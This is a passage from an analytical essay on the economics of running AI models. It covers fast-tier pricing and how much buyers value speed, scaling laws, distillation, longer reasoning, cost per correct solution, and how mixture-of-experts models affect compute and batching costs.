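| GPT-5.5 fast, in Codex at launch | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast, until 16 February 2026 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast, after 16 February 2026 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 fast | 2 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra Fast | 2 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, in the API | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, in Codex | 6 | 8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | 3 | 6 | 0.61 |
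| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |

Comparing each tier only with standard speed can mislead, because a customer considering Ultrafast could also buy Fast. Going from Fast to Ultrafast in the API triples the price of GPT-6 Astra and makes it 2.4 times as fast, so the upgrade is worth buying only if α is above 1.25. A buyer with an α of 1.1 would prefer Ultrafast to standard speed, but would prefer Fast to both.

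At GPT-6.2's promotional price, however, Ultrafast costs only 1.5 times as much as Fast, so anyone who values speed enough to buy Fast should buy Ultrafast instead. If the formula described every buyer, OpenAI would sell no Fast tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra until March.

### An estimate from the 2024 market

Erdil used the same formula to estimate α from the speeds that companies chose in 2024, when many of them sold access to the same open models. He assumed that customers pick the option with the highest value of speed^α / price, and that competition pushes every provider to the point on its cost curve that maximizes this ratio. He calculated the cost curves from his hardware model and looked for the α that best explained the speeds on offer. His text gives an α of about 3, although the caption of the table that applies this estimate gives 4.

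At the provider's best point, making tokens 1% faster raises the cost per token by α percent. An α of 3 means providers kept adding speed until the last 1% raised the cost by 3%. In Erdil's table, most models reach this point at a little over half their maximum speed. Llama 3 70B, for example, reaches it at 107 tokens per second out of a possible 189.

The speed that gives customers the most value for money depends heavily on the choice of α. At SemiAnalysis' costs for DeepSeek R1 on a GB300 rack, 167 tokens per second is better value than 95 or 240 if α is 3, but 95 is the best of the three if α is 1.

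Erdil's estimate is far above the current thresholds. If α were 3, a token at 2.5 times the speed would be worth 15.6 times as much, and even Opus 4.6's sixfold premium would have been a bargain. A buyer who valued speed this much wouldn't choose standard speed from a provider that offered a fast mode, let alone wait eight hours for a 40% discount. If all buyers did, providers presumably wouldn't offer standard and delayed service.

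The difference has several possible explanations. Someone reading a chatbot's answer as it appears benefits a lot from a rise in speed from 20 to 60 tokens per second but hardly at all from a rise from 200 to 600, so α may be high at 2024 speeds and lower at the speeds of today's fast tiers. Buyers also differ in how much they care about speed, and if each provider offers only one speed, the market may reflect the customers who care most.

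The estimate also depends on accurate cost curves. A provider with too few customers to fill its batches can offer high speeds at little extra cost, and might do so even if customers barely cared about speed. Erdil allows for limited demand in his simpler model but doesn't mention it when he estimates α. I would not rely much on the exact figure, particularly since the paper gives two.

### What a person's time is worth

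The formula also assumes that the buyer spends all of a fixed budget on tokens. Many buyers instead have one job to finish and somebody waiting for it. Suppose a programmer needs GPT-6.2 Astra to write 90,000 tokens, which takes half an hour at 50 tokens per second. The table leaves out input tokens and again assumes that Ultrafast is six times as fast as standard. The last column compares each option with the next slower one, and both Ultrafast rows with Fast.

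| Option | Time | Cost | Extra cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 8 hours | up to 8 hours | $2.16 | – |
| Within 2 hours | up to 2 hours | $2.52 | $0.06 |
| Standard | 30 minutes | $3.60 | $0.72 |
| Fast | 12 minutes | $7.20 | $12 |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February | 5 minutes | $10.80 | $31 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March | 5 minutes | $21.60 | $123 |

If the programmer costs $100 an hour and can do nothing else while waiting, Fast is clearly worth buying, and so is Ultrafast until the price doubles. The same job on Opus 4.6 in February would have cost $37.50 per hour saved, assuming the same standard speed. The programmer should have paid that too. The purchase would only have shown that people's time is expensive compared with tokens, even though the formula would have implied an α above 1.96.

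When AI researchers work unattended, running them faster saves no wages. The lab gains from speed only if the research finishes sooner, and it has to compare that gain with what additional copies would contribute.

Both companies market their fast tiers mainly to people who are waiting. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and rapid code changes, and standard speed for "long autonomous tasks where speed matters less". OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises customers to keep large asynchronous jobs off the fast tier, and describes Ultrafast as a service for interactive applications and coding. This advice is somewhat credible because it steers customers away from a more expensive product. But a company with little fast capacity has its own reasons to discourage heavy use, and Anthropic gave the same advice when fast output from Opus 4.7 still cost $150 per million tokens.

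The clearest evidence that speed helps research comes from OpenAI, which described its own use of Ultrafast in August 2026. Its researchers often start a batch of experiments overnight and review the results in the morning, and the company said Ultrafast was letting them fit several rounds into a working day. But OpenAI was advertising the product and gave no measurements. A person also reviewed each round, so the example doesn't show how much a team of unattended AI copies would gain.

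### What else the price includes

A list price can change without any change in the buyers. When Anthropic's introductory offer ended, the threshold for Opus 4.6 rose from 1.20 to 1.96, although the model and its speed stayed the same. OpenAI's Ultrafast price for GPT-6.2 will double on 1 March in the same way.

Prices also include margins, so the price multiple can be very different from the cost multiple. Suppose a provider sells standard tokens for $40 per million and they cost $8 to generate, while fast tokens sell for $80 and cost $40. The cost is five times as high and the price only twice as high, but the provider still earns $40 per million fast tokens. If it has idle chips, selling fast tokens adds to its profit. If it is short of chips, every million fast tokens displaces five million standard ones, and the provider gives up $160 of profit to earn $40. A high premium may therefore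 reflect a shortage of chips rather than strong demand for speed.

Fast capacity seems to be scarce at times. Anthropic sets separate usage limits for fast mode and returns an error when a customer exceeds them or when capacity runs out. OpenAI first offered Ultrafast to a small group of customers and promised wider access as capacity grew. When a provider rations a service, some customers who would pay the listed price can't buy it.

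Part of the premium can pay for reliability. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises enterprise customers 99.9% uptime and more than 80 tokens per second from GPT-5.6 Sol. It makes no such speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra, although fast mode doubles the price of both models.

Buyers may also get less speed than the advertised maximum. The speed Vercel reported for GPT-6 Astra's fast tier is only about 1.6 times the standard speed Artificial Analysis measured. The two figures come from different traffic, but a speedup that small would raise the threshold from 0.76 to 1.57.

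Fast mode does little to shorten the wait before the first token, which matters for agents that take many short steps. A step that waits 2.5 seconds and then generates 500 tokens at 54 per second takes about 11.8 seconds. Generating tokens 2.5 times as fast cuts this to 6.2 seconds, which makes the whole step only 1.9 times as fast and raises the threshold to about 1.1.

Switching speeds partway through a task also costs extra. Anthropic keeps separate caches for fast and standard requests, so a customer who turns on fast mode for the first time in a conversation pays the full fast input price for everything already in it. For Fable 5.2 with 200,000 tokens of context, that is $3.20, the same as the price of 40,000 tokens of fast output. An agent therefore can't cheaply speed up for a few urgent steps and then slow down again.

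### What sales by tier would show

Under the formula, a customer's decision to buy faster speed puts a lower limit on their α, and a decision to stay at standard speed puts an upper limit on it. A posted price alone gives neither limit, because it shows only what the seller hopes somebody will pay. Figures for how much customers buy at each speed would show how α varies across the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic should be able to produce these figures, since both already let customers break down their own usage by speed. Spending would be more informative than token counts. If customers spent half their money on a fast tier that charged twice as much per token, fast tokens would make up only a third of the total.

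The price change on 1 March 2027 could be especially useful, because the price doubles while the model and its speed should stay the same. If Ultrafast is six times as fast as standard and Fast is 2.5 times as fast, the formula predicts that Ultrafast buyers with an α below 0.76 will return to standard speed, those between 0.76 and 1.25 will move to Fast, and the rest will stay. The sizes of these groups would give a rough distribution of α among existing Ultrafast buyers, if OpenAI wasn't turning customers away before or after the change.

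To be useful for understanding AI research, the figures would also have to separate use by unattended agents from use by people at a screen. Someone who pays the fast price for an agent that runs overnight, with nobody waiting for it, is much better evidence that speed is worth buying for research than a programmer who pays to spend less time waiting. The most relevant users may not appear in sales figures at all, because AI companies run their own models on their own chips. Anthropic said in February that its teams had been building with the faster Opus 4.6 before customers could buy it, but it didn't say how much of their work ran at that speed.

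## What does a more capable model cost to run?

A company can spend its budget on a better model instead of on speed. OpenAI charges four times as much for a token from GPT-6.2 Astra as for one from GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists output from GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million tokens and output from GPT-6 Luna, a small model for everyday work at scale, at $0.50. The most direct way to make a model more capable is to make it larger, but a smaller model can often match a larger one by training or thinking for longer.

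### Why larger models make fewer errors

Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Loss falls predictably as developers add parameters and training text, and researchers call the formulas for this scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one in 2022:

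loss = 1.69 + 406 / parameters^0.34 + 411 / training tokens^0.28

The first term is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second is the error added by a limited number of parameters, and the third is the error added by limited training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and the same text, the second term would shrink to 0.038 and the third would stay the same. Developers therefore usually increase parameters and training text together. Other researchers later refitted the data and got different constants, so these numbers are only illustrative.

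Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token, and running it takes about two per parameter for each token processed. If a developer multiplies both the parameters and the training text by ten, training takes a hundred times as much compute and generating each token takes ten times as much. The compute needed to run a model therefore grows roughly with the square root of its training compute.

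### A model ten times as large

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so ten times the parameters means ten times the arithmetic and ten times as much reading from memory. The 8-billion-parameter model that cost just under one cent per million tokens on a full H100 would cost about nine cents with 80 billion parameters. This tenfold scaling is most accurate for short texts. With long texts, the chips also have to read stored results from the earlier text, and the amount of stored data usually grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

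Under the square-root rule for dense models, the larger model's top speed is also about a third of the small model's. Suppose a budget pays for 100 copies of the small model at its top speed of 300 tokens per second, or 30,000 tokens per second in total. The same budget buys 3,000 tokens per second from the large model, enough for about 32 copies at its top speed of about 95 tokens per second. The number of copies falls only about threefold because each copy generates tokens more slowly.

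If the lab needs both models to run at 95 tokens per second, the large one costs more than ten times as much per token. The small model can reach that speed with large batches, which are cheaper per token, while the large model is already at its maximum speed.

Many current models reduce this cost by using only some of their parameters for each token. Developers can also make a dense model more capable in several ways without making it larger.

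### Training a small model for longer

The scaling law implies that training on more text can make up for having fewer parameters. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in a report for Epoch AI, used this law to estimate that a developer can shrink a model to a fifth of its size without raising its loss by using about 16 times the original training compute, or to a tenth by using about 100 times. The developer pays for training once and saves money on every token afterwards, so a longer training run can lower the total cost of a heavily used model.

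This only works up to a point. By the formula above, a model with fewer than about 3 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss, however much text it was trained on, because the parameter term alone would be too large.

A developer can also train a large model and then remove most of its weights. In the pruning method that Villalobos and Atkinson analyzed, the developer deletes the 20% of weights closest to zero, retrains the rest and repeats. About ten rounds leave a tenth of the weights and take 4.5 times the original training compute. The evidence for this tradeoff came from image models.

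### Distilling a large model into a small one

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, using text that the larger model wrote or the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token. This material is often better for training than ordinary text, since it can include worked reasoning that people rarely write down.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on the output of R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. One was a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. Epoch AI has benchmark data for this model, for R1, and for a larger Qwen model that was not trained on R1's output. The data cover MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers.

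| Model | MATH Level 5 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 93% | 72% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from R1 | 87% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, ordinary version | 63% | 49% |

In mathematics, the small model came close to R1 and easily beat a model five times its size. On science questions it did slightly worse than the larger Qwen and far worse than R1, probably because a small model can learn a method of reasoning but has less room to store facts. The distilled model also writes much more before it answers, so part of its advantage in mathematics comes from longer thinking.

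### Thinking longer and trying again

A model that reasons in writing before it answers uses more tokens, so each answer costs more even though the price per token is the same. A lab can also run the model many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt independently has probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 10%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 65% with 10 attempts and 99% with 44.

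This calculation is optimistic because a model often repeats the same mistake. Someone also has to recognize the correct answer, which is easy for a program with automatic tests and much harder for a research idea.

In a well-known early study, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared longer thinking with larger size. They gave competition mathematics problems to a small version of Google's PaLM 2, which either revised its own answers several times or searched through many possible solutions while a second model scored the steps. A model about 14 times as large answered each problem once, and both models had the same total compute for training and running. The small model did better on easy and medium problems if the developer expected to run it relatively little. The large model did better on the hardest problems, and its advantage grew with heavier use.

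The effect of heavy use follows from the arithmetic. If the large model is M times the size of the small one, and R is the number of tokens a developer will generate divided by the number of training tokens, then equal total compute lets the small model use

M + 3(M − 1) / R

times as many tokens per answer. With M = 14 and R = 1, that is 53 times as many. As R grows, the number falls towards 14, because the developer's saving on training matters less and less. A lab that has already trained both models and is dividing up an inference budget is in this last position. Its small model gets 14 times as many tokens, and on hard problems that was often too few.

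By 2025, models had become much better at using extra thinking. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, answered without a separate reasoning stage, while o3-mini was a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. In Epoch AI's data, o3-mini at medium effort was more accurate and faster than GPT-4.5. The third benchmark is a practice version of a difficult American mathematics contest.

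| Benchmark | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 69% in 54 seconds | 74% in 19 seconds |
| MATH Level 5 | 79% in 74 seconds | 95% in 11 seconds |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 38% in 96 seconds | 64% in 78 seconds |

The two models also differed in their training, so thinking time alone doesn't explain the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a cleaner test, because Epoch ran the same model with different limits on its thinking. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 66% without extended thinking to 77% with a limit of 16,000 tokens, while the average time per question rose from 13 to 113 seconds. Raising the limit to 32,000 and 64,000 tokens did not raise accuracy further. On the contest problems, accuracy rose with each increase in the limit, from 22% without thinking to 47%, 53% and 58% at the same three limits.

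The best recent comparison uses three models that OpenAI released together in July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gives these scores at maximum effort on the firm's general capability index:

| Model | Score | Cost per task relative to Sol |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | about 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | about 20% |

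*How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that for every Terra setting, some setting of Luna or Sol scored higher at no extra cost, or as high for less. Luna's score of 51 is too low to match Terra's 55, so Sol must have reached at least 55 for no more than half of its maximum cost. Gaining the remaining points, four at most, therefore at least doubled Sol's cost. A buyer who chose Terra for its price would have done better with Sol at a lower effort setting.

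### Ten times the training for a tenth of the running cost

Villalobos and Atkinson combined evidence on several of these methods to estimate how far running a model for longer can replace training a better one. Their estimates start from models of GPT-4's generation.

| Kind of task | Extra compute to run the model | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very particular skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
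| Step-by-step reasoning, or work that splits into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check, such as code with tests or formal proofs | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They also expected that developers could cut the cost of running a model at least tenfold on most tasks by spending 10 to 100 times as much on training.

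Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* simplifies this trade-off by assuming that ten times as much training compute lets a developer run the model with a tenth of the compute at the same quality. A developer that spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on running the model could instead spend 10 on each, which cuts the total from 101 units to 20. Under this assumption, total compute is lowest when it is split equally between training and running the model. The assumption corresponds to c = 1 in Epoch's formula for output, I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. For other values of c, training should get c/(1 + c) of the total, which is two thirds if c is 2.

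Assuming that ten times the inference compute can replace ten times the training compute probably overstates what extra inference can do in research, where checking an answer can mean running an expensive experiment. Villalobos and Atkinson found that when checking was expensive, repeated attempts needed about 28 times the inference compute to replace ten times the training compute, and could replace no more than that. They also expected combinations of methods to save only a factor of 100 to 1,000 in total, because methods that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

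Some of the gain available from longer reasoning is also already in use. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson described existing models as using as little inference compute as possible for step-by-step reasoning. Today, customers can't turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. A lab that starts with such a model has less room to improve it by making it think longer.

### How much slower are more accurate models?

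More accurate models usually take longer to answer, because they are larger or generate more reasoning tokens. Epoch AI measured this using benchmark runs from 2025. For each benchmark, it kept only the models that were faster than every more accurate model, and fitted a line relating the logarithms of error rate and time per question. The last column below is calculated from that line.

| Benchmark | Increase in time that halves the error rate (90% interval) | Errors left after a tenfold increase in time |
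|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 6.0 times (5.3–11.3) | 41% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 2.8 times (2.4–3.3) | 21% |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.7 times (1.5–2.4) | 5% |

On GPQA Diamond, the fastest of these models was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took about one second per question and got 28% right. The most accurate was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 61 seconds per question and got 84% right. Extra time improved accuracy much less here than in mathematics, which again suggests that thinking does not make up well for missing knowledge.

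The fits use only 8 to 12 models each, most of them from OpenAI and Google. Without these two companies' models, halving the error rate took 8.9, 3.0 and 2.5 times as long, in the table's order. Time also depends on each provider's hardware and batch sizes, so these figures can't be read as costs. All three benchmarks consist of single questions with known answers, whereas an AI researcher has to take many steps in a row.

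### Why an expensive token can give a cheaper result

*Cost-of-Pass* proposes comparing models by the expected cost of one correct solution. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so

cost of a correct solution = cost per attempt / success rate

By this measure, small models were the best value for basic arithmetic and similar tasks, large models for tasks that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models, despite their higher cost per token, for complex quantitative problems. Taking a majority vote over several answers, or asking a model to refine its own answer, rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the cost.

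GPT-6.2 Sol does well on this measure for tasks it can complete. According to OpenAI's figures in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. Sol's tokens cost a quarter as much as Astra's, so it must also have used somewhat fewer of them.

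Astra is cheaper than Sol when Sol fails often enough, or when each failure is expensive. Suppose an attempt costs $5 with Astra and $1 with Sol, and they succeed 80% and 60% of the time (the success rates are made up). A correct solution then costs $6.25 from Astra and $1.67 from Sol. But if checking each attempt costs $20, a correct solution costs $31.25 from Astra and $35 from Sol. In this example, Astra is cheaper whenever a check costs more than $11. In AI research, a check may be an experiment that costs far more than the tokens.

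Sol's success rate also varies by task. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on one part of its coding index because it omitted key facts from its answers more often. Astra's overall coding score matched its predecessor's.

A more capable model may also need fewer tokens for the same job. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra used a third as many on coding tasks at maximum effort. Astra cost $7.09 per task, about 15% more than Sol, and scored 62 to Sol's 55. If the scores are treated as success rates, each success cost $11.40 with Astra and $11.20 with Sol, a much smaller difference than the one in token prices.

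The averages don't show how results differ between tasks. On Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the coding index, Astra scored 56% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37%. On DeepSWE, another benchmark in the index, Astra scored 68% and Sol scored 72%. If Astra's attempts also cost 15% more than Sol's on these two benchmarks, each Astra success would have cost about a quarter less than Sol's on Terminal-Bench and about a fifth more on DeepSWE.

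OpenAI says Astra's estimated cost per task was lower than that of earlier models in several evaluations. Artificial Analysis' results at maximum effort don't support this as a general rule, since Astra cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index. Customers can lower the bill by choosing less effort, and Astra's cost on that index ranged from $0.82 to $3.26 per task depending on the effort setting.

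Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported that the new, smaller model scored one point below Astra's best score at $0.72 per task. Astra cost $0.82 per task even at low effort, which was now hard to justify unless it scored almost as well at that setting as it did at maximum effort.

Using fewer tokens also saves time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* lists Astra at 54 tokens per second and GPT-5.6 Sol at 68. If Astra's output on coding tasks were two thirds smaller than Sol's, as its total token use is, it would finish writing in about 42% of the time Sol takes.

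## How do mixture-of-experts models change the cost of capability?

A dense model with ten times the parameters needs about ten times as much compute per token. A mixture-of-experts model needs much less compute than a dense model of the same size because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

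### How routing works

Each layer of a standard language model has two main parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier text, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, replace the single large one. A small network called a router scores every expert for the current token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores. It then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher. Every layer has its own router and experts, and the router may choose different experts for the next token.

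Routers can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, so developers adjust training to spread tokens more evenly. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

The arithmetic for each token is about two operations per active parameter. The memory needed depends on the total parameters, because the next token could need any of the experts. The table gives both for three DeepSeek models, with figures for the two newer ones from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

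| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total divided by active | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 74 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 1,600 billion | 49 billion | 33 | 98 billion |

V4 Pro stores 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 but does only 1.3 times as much arithmetic per token. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights need 800 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of almost three of the largest current GPU packages. A dense model with 49 billion parameters would need about 25 gigabytes at the same precision. Total sizes are still growing, and Kimi's K3, an open model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

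Experts don't reduce the arithmetic needed for attention, which makes up most of the total when texts are very long. DeepSeek reduced it separately by compressing the stored results from earlier text. With a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, although it has more active parameters.

### What do extra experts add?

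For a given amount of training compute, adding experts lowers a model's loss. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (*Parameters vs FLOPs*, 2025) trained models with different shares of inactive experts and found that the sparsest did best at every training budget they tried. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones, but fewer active parameters. Using fewer parameters per token reduces the compute needed for each token, so the developer can train on more text with the same budget.

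*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this with a formula fitted to more than 280 training runs. With 10^22 operations of training compute, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens. For the same compute, the best model with 32 experts per layer, one active at a time, has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens. It has a lower loss than the dense model and needs 35% less arithmetic to generate each token.

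A model's total parameter count can predict its performance better than its active parameter count does. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in performance between models, and active parameters alone explained 64%. These percentages depend on which models the researchers chose to train. Among models with the same total parameter count, those that used more of their experts performed better, so active parameters still mattered.

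### How large a dense model does a sparse one match?

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the advantage as the compute a dense model needs to reach some loss, divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach the same loss. They call this ratio efficiency leverage. If both models train on the same text, it is also roughly the ratio of their arithmetic per token. From more than 300 trained models, they fitted a formula that is very close to

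leverage = (A + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀ C − 0.117 log₂ G + 0.0167 (log₂ G)²)

A is the share of experts that are active, C is the training compute, and G measures how finely the developer divides the layer into experts. A higher G means smaller experts, and the formula predicts the best results when G is about 11.

With C at 10^22 operations and G at 12, a model that activates 12.5% of its experts has a leverage of 3.6. Activating 3.1% raises the leverage to 7.2, and activating 0.8% raises it to 11. The last step requires storing about four times as many experts but makes the model only about 1.5 times as efficient. Even with unlimited experts, the leverage would stay below 15.

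Tian and colleagues tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model, had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token. The other was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and on a set of benchmarks Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0. Ling-mini-beta matched a model with seven times its active parameters, but its weights needed almost three times as much memory.

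Leverage also grows with training compute. If V4 Pro had the same A and G as the example, the formula would give it a leverage of about 14, making it equivalent to a dense model with roughly 700 billion parameters. This estimate is little more than a guess, because V4 Pro's training took about 30,000 times the largest compute budget used to study the effects of A and G.

### The best number of experts depends on the hardware

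These results don't justify adding experts without limit. When Abnar and colleagues made models sparser while holding total parameters fixed, loss fell at first, then rose because each token got too little computation. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for three amounts of memory, allowing for 16,000 tokens of stored text.

| Training compute (operations) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
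|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A mixture-of-experts model with only one expert is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A developer with a lot of training compute and little memory should train a dense model, so that it uses every parameter it can store. Abnar and colleagues report the same pattern in one part of their paper, although their summary states the opposite.

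Very sparse models also use training hardware less efficiently. Splitting the work among many small experts requires more communication and more small operations, each with its own delay, so the chips spend less of their time on useful arithmetic. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a scaling law in which the best model was always the sparsest they had tested, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive. They then estimated what four servers with NVIDIA's B200 chips could train in five days. The servers couldn't finish the training planned for the sparsest model, and a somewhat denser one reached a loss 0.031 lower.

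### Extra experts help recall more than reasoning

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide differences between tasks. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. Performance on trivia and common-sense questions kept improving as the number of experts increased. Performance on school mathematics problems improved up to a point and then got worse, even though training loss was still falling. Among models with many active parameters, the denser ones did better at mathematics. A separate set of models trained mainly on code showed the same pattern in programming.

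Tian and colleagues' results are more mixed. Ling-mini-beta had higher average scores than the dense model in both mathematics and code, but on BBH, a collection of difficult tasks that often need several steps of reasoning, it scored 35.7 and the dense model scored 48.0.

Longer thinking adds computation without adding parameters, but it may only partly fix the problem. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse models gained more from step-by-step reasoning than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. Nakamura and colleagues had models answer each math problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Separately, they trained the models further with reinforcement learning. Both methods raised scores, but the models with too many experts still did worse than the denser ones.

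A shortage of training text may explain part of this. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, models reasoned best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, and they expect that more text would favor sparser models. V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 21 per total parameter. The figure of 20 comes from much smaller models, though, and may not apply to one of V4 Pro's size.

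DeepSeek's own comparison of V4 Flash and V4 Pro also shows different results for knowledge and reasoning. Flash does worse on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size, but comes close to Pro on reasoning when it has more thinking tokens. It still trails on the hardest agent tasks, which are probably the most similar of these tests to AI research. Pro has more total and more active parameters, so the comparison doesn't show which explains Pro's better results.

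### Small batches lose the saving

In a dense model, one read of the weights serves every request in the batch, so a full batch lowers the cost of each request. In a sparse model, each request uses its own selection of experts, so the requests in a small batch share much less of the reading.

Let S be the number of experts divided by the number active for each token. The chance that one token doesn't use a particular expert is 1 − 1/S. If tokens choose experts independently and evenly, the chance that none of the b tokens in a batch uses it is (1 − 1/S)^b. Erdil therefore estimates the share of expert weights that the chips must read in each pass as

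share read = 1 − (1 − 1/S)^b

Ling-mini-beta uses 12 of 384 experts, so S is 32. The chips read 3% of the expert weights for one request, 22% for 8, 64% for 32 and 98% for 128. Additional requests then share the same reads, as in a dense model.

Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart are useful for comparing costs because they perform about equally well. The table applies the simple cost model to one H100 chip at $2 an hour, with 16-bit weights and short texts.

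| Simultaneous requests | Share of expert weights read | Dense model, cents per million tokens | Sparse model, cents per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 206 | 29 |
| 8 | 22% | 26 | 18 |
| 32 | 64% | 6.4 | 11.9 |
| 128 | 98% | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 512 | 100% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 2,048 | 100% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 6,240 | 100% | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The sparse model is seven times cheaper than the dense model for a single request and for a very large batch. In batches of about 13 to 870 requests, it costs more, because the chip must read most or all of the sparse model's 17.5 billion parameters and has too few requests to spread that cost across. The dense model reaches its minimum cost at about 300 requests, while the sparse model needs about 6,200. In general, this critical batch size is larger for a sparse model than for a dense one by the ratio of the sparse model's total to active parameters.

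The sparse model's low cost for a single request doesn't help a buyer on a budget much, since 29 cents is still about 300 times the model's minimum. Reading so few weights does increase speed, which is part of the reason DeepSeek-V3 has a higher top speed on H100s than Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with fewer total parameters. But in Erdil's detailed model, V3 reaches its top speed with 14 chips working on one request, which costs $36 per million tokens at $2 per chip-hour. Serving 247 requests on 54 chips, at 116 tokens per second per request, costs $1.10 per million tokens.

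Even 247 requests is a small batch for V3, whose critical batch size on H100s is about 5,500. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B costs $0.27 per million tokens at a similar speed, a quarter of V3's cost, although Llama has almost twice as many active parameters. A buyer who looked only at active parameters would expect V3 to cost half as much as Llama, though V3 is a much better model and is worth more per token.

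### Spreading the experts over many chips

The large batches that make sparse models cheap to run don't fit on one chip. An 80-gigabyte H100 loaded with Ling-mini-beta's weights has room for the stored results from about 1.1 million tokens of text. With 6,240 requests, each would get fewer than 180 tokens.

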